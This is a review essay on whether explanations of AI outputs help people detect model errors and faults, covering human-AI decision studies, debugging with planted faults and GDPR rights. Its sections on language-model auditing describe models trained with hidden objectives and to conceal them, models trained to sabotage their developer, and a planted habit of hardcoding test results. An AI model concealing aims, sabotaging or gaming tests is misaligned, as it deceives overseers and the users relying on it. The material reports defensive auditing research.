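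These d′ values are only illustrations, because a d′ calculated from group averages is not the average of the individual d′ values, and a small change in a rate near 100% makes a large change in z. The bigger problem is that the model made so few errors. It missed 2 of the 28 defects, and its balanced accuracy of 95.6% implies that it wrongly flagged 3 of the 172 faultless boards, which makes five errors in 200 outputs. The same arithmetic gives five errors in the 50 X-rays, with two missed lesions and three wrongly flagged healthy images. All participants in an experiment saw the same five errors, so recruiting more people would not show whether heatmaps help with other errors.

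The model made so few errors that catching them contributed little to the factory's gain. The averages imply that each worker made about 13 mistakes without heatmaps and about 3 with them. Overruling more of the model's wrong outputs accounts for about 0.5 of that reduction of 10. The rest came from overruling fewer correct outputs, including cases where the model had flagged a defect and the worker had dismissed it. The reduction is useful to the factory either way, but it provides little evidence on whether heatmaps protect against a failing model.

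The radiologists made about 14 or 15 mistakes each without heatmaps and 10 or 11 with them. The model alone made five. The radiologists' balanced accuracy with heatmaps was slightly above the model's 82.2%, because they found 90.4% of the lesions and it found 71.4%. Senoner and colleagues think radiologists are cautious with or without heatmaps because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, which would explain why heatmaps didn't change the share of lesions found. Heatmaps did reduce the number of healthy images that radiologists flagged.

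In both experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that this is a higher share than the participants see at work. Inspectors who find a defect in only one of every thousand boards may become much more willing to trust the model.

### When the model is wrong in a consistent way

A model can also err in one direction for a whole class of patients, and then clinicians see many more than five wrong outputs. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians against such errors in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart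 failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

Patient Safety Learning's summary of the results, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Their accuracy fell 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

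So following a bad model led the clinicians to worse decisions than they would have made alone. Senoner and colleagues put the benefit of adding explanations to the model in this study at 1.5 points, well below the benefit they found in their own results. They suspect that seeing biased explanations made the clinicians trust the good ones less. That is possible, but if the biased explanations had made the clinicians wary, the clinicians would probably have followed the biased predictions less.

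Accuracy figures like these can't separate d′ from the threshold, because they don't show how often clinicians rejected correct predictions. But they show that clinicians accepted enough wrong predictions to do harm, and that showing an explanation with the prediction was not enough to stop them. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better tools to communicate why a model makes a specific decision.

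An experiment with brain scans had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and practice could have produced it, because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order. The review rated this study as having a low risk of bias, a rating it gave to only 15.7% of the studies it covered.

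### Can the person check the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that how accurately it describes the model's reasoning matters much less. This would explain why a heatmap helps someone inspecting a circuit board more than someone reading an X-ray.

Their main example is the maze task that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, where the question is whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path may take a long search. But if the model answers "yes" and draws its path, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes time only in proportion to the path's length. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where finding a solution is slow but checking one is fast.

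When checking is cheap and reliable, even a terrible model is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a model that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes and is right 10% of the time. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. If both can tell perfectly when the model is right, they accept its answer in those cases and work out the others themselves:

accuracy = a + (1 − a) × p

With a = 0.1 for the model, Avery (p = 0.8) reaches 82% and Blake (p = 0.5) reaches 55%. Both score higher than the model does and higher than they do unaided.

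Highlighted text can let readers check a model's answer in one task but not in another. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, that sentence is enough to check the answer. But suppose a model labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, when the review goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will agree with the wrong answer.

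Fok and Weld describe this as being plausible but wrong, and think it is why explanations so rarely expose errors. A model can also give a bad reason for a correct answer. For example, it might diagnose lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this on the heatmap knows the reasoning is bad, but the patient may still have cancer, so she has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

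To support the theory, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from 25 studies. In five tasks the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did better when people saw the model's answers and confidence without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public. In doubtful cases, they could easily have judged an explanation checkable because it had worked.

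Results published after the theory are a fairer test of it, because Fok and Weld did not have them when they drew up their list. The list classed heatmaps for image recognition as not allowing verification, but under the theory that depends on the task. A factory worker can compare the spot marked by a heatmap with the same spot on the reference picture and see that a component is missing. Untrained people from Mechanical Turk gained almost as much from the heatmaps as the workers did (6.3 points of balanced accuracy), as one would expect if checking depends more on eyesight than on expertise.

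A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the lesion. The heatmap shows her where the model detected something, but she still has to decide what it is. The experiment's averages fit this explanation. Radiologists with heatmaps missed fewer than one of the seven lesions on average, so they must have caught more than one of the two that the model missed. They overruled only about 2.5 of the model's five errors, so they corrected at most 1.2 of its three false alarms on healthy images and accepted the rest. Perhaps the heatmap drew their attention to patches that the model had mistaken for lesions, and they made the same mistake.

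The biased predictions in the *JAMA* study also fit Fok and Weld's argument, because an explanation of why a model predicted heart failure gives a clinician little independent evidence about the patient's heart. If they are right, the clearer explanations that Jabbour hopes for would not be enough. The visible weights in the apartment experiments had the same limitation. People could use them to check the arithmetic behind a wrong price, but not to find out that the price was wrong.

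*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied lay people reading radiology reports and found that explanations reduced errors even when the AI's recommendation was wrong. It attributes this to explanations prompting readers to monitor their own thinking. If so, an explanation can help by making people stop and reconsider, even if it gives them no way to check the answer.

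Fok and Weld also set out limits to the theory. Checking often works in one direction only. If a path runs through a wall, the person knows that the path is bad, but the maze may still have a solution. A defect heatmap probably has the same weakness, because an unmarked board may still have a defect that the model missed. The person must also know enough to recognise a right answer. Checkability is also a matter of degree, so a path with the last tenth missing would probably still save people effort. Decision theorists would add that information can improve a decision by changing how likely each answer seems, even if it verifies none of them.

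Some outputs can't be checked, whatever the display shows. Two loan applicants might have identical records and scores, yet one later repays and the other defaults. The model's prediction would be right for only one of them, and nobody could have known in advance which one. Fok and Weld conclude that it makes little sense to call a loan officer's reliance on the model appropriate when the prediction turns out right and inappropriate when it turns out wrong. They would judge her by whether she follows the model when she can expect it to do better than she would. A study of error detection therefore needs errors that a careful person could have found, such as the late payments caused by the bank's computers.

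### Language models and convincing reasons

A chatbot can produce a fluent argument for a false answer as easily as for a true one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, therefore distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent to people) from its faithfulness and its utility (whether it helps people achieve their goal). According to Fok and Weld's list, written reasons helped people answer trivia questions and questions about Wikipedia articles, but did not help them predict share prices.

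*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which explanations written by language models led people to accept wrong outputs, as well as evidence that such explanations can help people spot untrustworthy news articles. The paper's own experiment gave people something to check the explanations against. The thesis reprints the paper as a chapter, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

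The 208 participants each judged eight claims taken from fact-checking websites, for instance that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, had labelled each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used. For each claim, people chose between using the model's prediction and doing more research.

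In an early trial, people decided whether each claim was true. They read the documents and largely ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. The trial suggests that people may not need the model's verdict when the evidence is short and easy to reach.

If choosing more research counts as overruling, the results look like this:

| Display | Wrong predictions overruled | Right predictions overruled | d′ |
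|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 61% | 24% | 1.0 |
| Explanation of the certainty | 68% | 29% | 1.0 |
| No explanation | 64% | 27% | 1.0 |

The d′ values again come from the group averages. People could somewhat distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, and neither explanation changed that. The explanation of certainty had the highest rates in both columns, but the displays did not differ detectably in how often people followed the model (p = 0.164).

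People in all three groups named the documents more often than any other source as a basis for their decisions. Those without explanations were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations). Explanations therefore seem to have replaced some checking without making people worse at spotting errors. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the model successfully. But every group had that access, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without it. Choosing more research is also weaker evidence that someone noticed an error than declaring the model wrong, because some people may have chosen it only because they were unsure.

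Placing the documents on the same screen made people more likely to look at them. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while in earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10 to 28% of people clicked. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of credibility. Several took statistics as one such sign, so a false document that sounds precise could mislead them.

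### Citations for a chatbot's numbers

Product managers and other office workers now ask chatbots to analyse data, and a single number in the answer may depend on several hidden steps. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that reports that 31.3% of users abandon an online shop between filling a cart and checking out. The chatbot's code shows that this figure covers only South African mobile visitors and is the difference between the 67.3% who filled a cart and the 36% who reached the checkout, but a manager who can't program will not find that out.

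Their system attaches a citation to each number. When the reader moves the cursor over the citation, a panel shows, in order, which visitors the chatbot selected, what it counted and how it combined the results.

In their first experiment, 90 people rated ten statements about an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 0.93 without explanations, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with citations. All ten statements were correct, so by itself this result shows only that explanations make statements more believable.

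The second experiment had 90 new participants and included errors in four of the ten statements. In one, the chatbot had changed "1,844 times higher" to "over 2,000 times higher". In another, it had failed to select only visitors aged 45 to 70 and reported a figure for all ages as if it applied to that group.

| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
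| Incorrect statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without explanations, people rated the incorrect statements slightly higher than the correct ones. With citations, they firmly rejected the incorrect ones. However, the citation display marked each wrong number in red and highlighted the conflicting figure in the panel, so people only had to trust the system, not find the errors themselves. No group saw citations without the red marks, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have found the errors from the steps alone.

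The people who saw code had no such help. Many had little or no programming experience, but the group still rated the incorrect statements 1.6 points lower than people without explanations did (p < 0.001). This is better evidence that people can find a chatbot's mistakes when they can see its work, though their average rating of 0.03 means they were undecided. One participant wrote that the facts mostly matched the code.

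Law and colleagues measured how accurate the statements seemed, not what people would have done about them, and they warn against drawing practical conclusions too quickly. Their system also always marked the right numbers in red. A real checker will miss some errors and show them in the same blue as correct numbers, with a panel of steps under each. If the missing age filter were one of those errors, a manager could detect it only by noticing that the steps don't include it.

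## Can developers find faults in a model?

If a failure in the bank's computers gives one applicant two false late payments, the model gives one wrong score, which the officer can correct. But if the computers fail for a month and the lender trains its model on that month's records, the model might learn the wrong weight for late payments and keep misjudging applicants, however many single cases the officer corrects. This is a fault in the model, and it is the developer's job to find it. It can be hard to spot because a faulty model may still be right most of the time, especially on test data with the same defect as the training data.

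*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model or the inputs it receives in use. Research on language models has since added another kind of fault, a hidden aim that someone trains into a model while also training the model not to reveal it. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Fault | What it could look like at a lender |
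|---|---|
| Mislabelled training data | The records list some borrowers who repaid as defaulters |
| Reliance on an irrelevant cue | Most past defaulters applied at one branch, so the model marks down anyone who applies there |
| Damage to the model | A software update resets one weight to zero |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A new form records income per year instead of per month |
| Hidden aim | The lender's chatbot steers customers to the dearest loan and denies it when they ask |

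### Planting a fault

Developers don't have a list of everything that is wrong with a real model, so they can't tell what share of its faults a tool reveals. Researchers get round this by planting the fault themselves:

1. They train one model with a known fault and another without it.
2. They check that the fault took hold.
3. They give some investigators the tool and withhold it from others, at random, without telling either group what the fault is.
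4. They record how many investigators find the fault, how long they take, and how many report a fault in the sound model.

For the second step, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a simple score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not put in the class linked to it, added the cue, and ran the model again:

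spurious score = images that move into the linked class / all images tested

They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

In the third step, the investigators without the tool should keep everything else a developer would have, such as the model's outputs and the training data. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the tool's uplift.

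The sound model in the fourth step helps identify tools that just make people suspicious. Suppose 80% of developers with a tool report a fault in the faulty model, compared with 50% of those without it, an uplift of 30 points. But suppose 60% of the developers with the tool also report a fault in the sound model, compared with 15% of those without it. Then d′ is 0.6 with the tool and 1.0 without it, which means the tool has made developers worse at telling the two models apart.

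### Wolves and snow

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they deliberately trained a faulty image classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten photographs of wolves and huskies with a classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky in the snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

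| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanations, helped by two revealing mistakes among the ten predictions. The explanations probably persuaded most of the others, but a second look at the photographs may also have helped, and no group took a second look without explanations. The experiment also didn't include a classifier that worked properly, so we don't know how many students would have blamed the background even if the model hadn't relied on it.

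A second experiment in the same paper was closer to a choice that developers face. Two classifiers sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. The first relied partly on message headers and authors' names, and got 94.0% right on test posts from the same source but only 57.3% on web pages about religion. The researchers trained the second on data from which they had removed many of these clues, and it got 88.6% right on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages. A developer who went by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. People from Mechanical Turk who compared explanations of a few posts were good at picking the better one. The explanations revealed a problem that test accuracy did not show, although the researchers did not test how well people could choose from the posts and outputs alone.

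### Testing other kinds of fault

A heatmap can easily show that a model relies on snow in a photograph, because snow is visible and covers a definite area. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) started with a similar fault. They trained a network on pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in a bamboo forest. With no animal in view, the network could still tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time. They applied 15 attribution methods to it, and the heatmaps gave weight to the background.

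The same methods did much worse on other faults. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the heatmaps for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a network trained with the right labels, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Some methods also produced almost the same heatmap after the researchers erased what the network's upper layers had learned.

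In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's outputs and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Depending on the heatmap method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for the model with flipped labels. People rejected the model with flipped labels most clearly, even though the heatmaps had failed to show its fault. They said they had relied mainly on its outputs, because they could see that the breeds were wrong. Most people said that the heatmap for the model that relied on backgrounds had not highlighted what they expected, but they were less sure about rejecting that model.

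Adebayo and colleagues warn that participants may have relied on the model's outputs because they know what dogs look like. Someone testing a model on unfamiliar material could not rely on the outputs in this way. Everyone in the study also saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether the heatmaps helped.

### When nobody has named the cue

The 2022 study tested what happens when developers don't know which cue to look for. One of its faulty models estimated children's ages from X-rays of their hands. The researchers had pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, and the model had learned to use the tag. They also made models that relied on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

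When an X-ray contained the tag, heatmaps of the faulty model highlighted it fairly well. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap, which marks only the tag, was 0.65 to 0.81 across the four attribution methods in the study. But heatmaps of the normal model, which didn't use the tag, also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who sees a tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model is using it. None of the methods could reliably show that a model relied on the blur.

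A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. On X-rays without a tag, three of the four methods produced somewhat different heatmaps for the faulty and normal models. In practice, however, a developer has only one model, so she can't make this comparison. She would have to suspect the tag first and then test an image that contained it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. They warned some participants about possible irrelevant cues and gave the others no warning. The participants saw the model's outputs with one of three kinds of explanation or none:

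- a heatmap
- a concept score, which measures how strongly an output depends on something the user names, such as a stripe pattern
- the training images that had most influenced the output

These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Display | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
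| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the concept score was effective, and only when people also had a warning. They judged effectiveness by whether people rejected the faulty model, and only the group with both the concept score and a warning gave it a median rating below 3.

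The tools look slightly better when compared with outputs alone. People who saw only outputs rated the faulty model as highly as the normal one, or higher, while people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated it one point lower, even without a warning. These explanations may therefore have led people to doubt a model they would otherwise have approved, which could be enough to make a careful developer investigate. People who saw influential training images were lukewarm about both models. However, medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle whether the explanations helped.

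### Experienced data scientists miss planted faults too

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task about predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven other data scientists from a large technology company explored the data and a model. Some used SHAP, and the rest used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature and lets the user look at every curve.

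For one planted problem, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the model's predictions jump at age 38. Each question directed participants to where the problem was, and the one for this problem asked how age related to income. The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer as finding the problem.

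| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One job category under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands for working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

The questions about the last two problems nearly revealed the answers. One was simply whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today. Participants succeeded in 11 of 44 chances on the four defects in the data themselves, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some used the charts to explain the problem away. One wrote of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

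A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience tested whether they would notice when charts made no sense. Half saw normal charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But few people in either group voiced any suspicion, and the two groups did not differ in how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Only 18.3% of participants rated its readiness low.

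Kaur and colleagues had no group that worked without an interpretability tool, so their studies don't show whether the tools made people better or worse at finding faults. But they show that trained users can accept a fault even when a chart displays it clearly. People using the generalized additive model's charts read them more accurately than people using SHAP's, and were more sceptical of the model when the names had been rearranged.

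### Finding a trigger that is missing from the data

Some faults stay hidden until an unusual input sets them off. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in an image classifier. Such faults are called trojans, and each one links a trigger to a wrong answer. There were three kinds:

- Patches: adding a small smiley face to any picture made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time.
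- Styles: repainting any picture in the texture of elephant skin made it answer "ice cream" every time.
- Natural objects: a fork anywhere in a photograph made it answer "cicada" 31% of the time.

Casper and colleagues first gave attribution methods an unrealistic advantage by applying them to pictures that contained the patch. They measured how closely each heatmap matched the patch's location. Most of the 16 methods struggled to do better than an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using any information about the network.

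A developer who had such pictures could see the wrong answers without a heatmap. The harder task is to find the trigger without them. Feature synthesis tools try to do this by generating images that push the network towards a chosen answer. If the images for "cicada" keep looking like forks, a fork may be the trigger. The researchers tested nine of these tools, two of them new, with 1,000 people. Each person saw the images from one tool, or from all nine together, and tried to pick each trigger from a list of eight. Random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time.

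The best tools did much better than guessing, but none led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. No tool worked for the style triggers. Showing the images from all nine tools together gave the best results, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These scores are probably higher than a real developer's would be, because a real developer would have no list of eight options. The participants also couldn't answer that there was no trigger, so the test did not measure false alarms. Under the test's assumptions, the developer could not search the training data. Each patch appeared in one of every 3,000 training images, and someone with the whole training set might have found it by looking for images with strange labels.

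### Language models with planted secrets

A developer can look for a chatbot's faults by asking it about them directly. To make this shortcut harder, Marks and colleagues trained a language model in 2025 to pursue a hidden objective and then to conceal it. Teams that did not know the objective tried to find it, in what researchers call an auditing game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. We can learn little about which tools helped from four teams and one model, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

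Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead of people, and 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two separate copies of the model, training one on example conversations and the other on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. They then made two versions of each of these 28 models, one trained with a milder method not to reveal its behaviour and the other with a stronger method.

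The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. Some tools only produced more text. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply and the target continues. Other tools used the target's internals. One was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the target's internal activity into features, many with readable labels such as "criticism of government". Another, called steering, changes the internal activity to push the target's replies, for example, towards honesty.

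After a fixed amount of work, the agent made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It did this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Prefilling and two similar tools, with its own prompts | 34.5 to 35.0% |
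| Prefilling, with prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Generating the user's side of the chat, with prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |

The three best tools all produce more varied text from the target. Tools that used the target's internals helped only on some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the milder method of concealment, but made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. With the stronger method of concealment, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

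When an agent could only chat with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But prefilling with prompts from a second model succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts without using the sceptical model's internals.

If clever prompting alone can extract the hidden information, an investigator's success with an interpretability tool does not show that the tool helped. *Pando* (2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and addresses it by planting a known decision tree in a model, limiting how many questions the investigator may ask, and controlling whether the model's own explanations are available.

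### Useful evidence, wrong conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. They suggest three reasons. First, the agent often neglected its tools. In two thirds of the attempts that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. Second, some tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Third, the agent sometimes saw the evidence and missed its meaning. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and did not find the cheating.

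The data scientist who saw a jump at age 38 and accepted it was in a similar position. In both cases the tool showed the fault, but the investigator still had to think of the right explanation for it.

In the benchmark, an agent with ten guesses can be wrong nine times and still succeed, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. None of the tools let the agent search the training data. Haiku is also a weak investigator by late 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well.

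### Audits before release

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at the same time. Anthropic developed it for its safety assessment of Claude 4. The agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, such as a tendency the company calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The agent works by reading outputs, so its success is not evidence that tools for looking inside a model work.

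In January 2026, Anthropic researchers tested the full audit that the company carries out before releasing a model (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person and an automated agent worked together to examine five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. They identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models.

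The harmless models make this a better test than most, because the auditors could have raised a false alarm. But there were only five models, and someone guessing by coin toss would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues limit their claim to open sabotage. A person and an agent produced the result together, so it can't be credited to any single tool.

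### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan usually creates a very strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer. Their natural-object triggers, which they consider the most realistic, worked only 31 to 43% of the time, while the patches and styles worked 82 to 100% of the time. In language models, brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of the model's internal activity, but a fault that emerges gradually in ordinary training might be spread more widely. Casper and colleagues also note that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown faults.

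Other planted faults may be too hard to find, because researchers deliberately train the model to hide them. An ordinary fault, such as a mislabelled X-ray, isn't hidden on purpose. Some planted faults also seldom show up in the model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the planted behaviour is too weak, rather than that the auditor's tool is poor.

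Small choices in training can also affect how hard a fault is to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted gender and race biases in medical language models and had an AI auditor look for them. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its own text, the more often the auditor succeeded without looking inside the model (a correlation of 0.79). Training a model to mention its bias more often will therefore make tools that read text look better.

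The ranking of tools on planted faults, like their success rates, may not carry over to natural faults. In AuditBench, tools that used the models' internals helped on one kind of planted fault and did harm on another. *Would this change your answer?* also says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours transfer to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on faults planted in many different ways. Researchers can also look for natural faults with clear physical causes, such as one cited by Adebayo and colleagues, in which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the image.

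### From finding a fault to repairing it

A diagnosis is most useful when it points to something a developer can change. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on their faulty classifier of religious posts. Mechanical Turk workers with no training in machine learning read explanations of ten posts and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to more workers. Each sequence of three rounds took about 11 minutes. Afterward, the classifier did much better on the religious web pages, which none of the workers had seen.

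That repair was easy because the explanation listed words, which the developer could delete. Fixing a fault found with a heatmap takes more work. A developer who learns that a network uses the sky to recognise birds still has to collect pictures of birds against other backgrounds, or edit out the backgrounds, and then retrain the network. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, 8 of the 11 data scientists recognised that explanations of 20 wrong outputs did not tell them how to improve the model.

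Developers can sometimes repair a fault without understanding it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known failures of language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured the results. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. People had already found these failures and learned to measure them, so the experiment did not test whether new ones could be found.

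A better score on a benchmark may also overstate the repair. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that such evaluations only approximate real misbehaviour, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. In AuditBench, models trained not to reveal their planted behaviours became much less likely to admit to them, but the behaviours remained. A developer who measured only the admissions would have thought the fault was gone.

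If a developer stops a simple loan model from using the branch where people applied, the model may recover most of the same information from their postcodes. To find out, she would have to check whether the score changes between applicants who differ only in their postcode.

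## Can people check a decision for unfairness or contest it?

A developer can run the loan model on two applicants who differ only in their postcode. The regulator wants to know whether the score treats one group worse than another, but may have only the lender's documents and a sample of past decisions. The refused applicant wants to overturn the refusal or get a different answer next time, but has only a letter. Several laws entitle them to information, but information that helps with one of these aims can be useless for another.

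### What the law entitles people to

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions a company makes about people solely by automated means. People can ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved". They can also give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled on what counts as meaningful information about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because a credit assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, had automatically rated her a poor risk. The company told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should get the formula, her value for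 each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced in the year around her assessment.

The judges in Luxembourg instead said that the main purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision, so the company must explain, in a form they can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Vienna court could, however, accept a statement of how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

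The company can't refuse outright by citing trade secrets. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

People have a separate right to see the data a company holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. For the applicant whose two late payments came from a failure in the bank's computers, this right may be more useful than any explanation of the model's logic.

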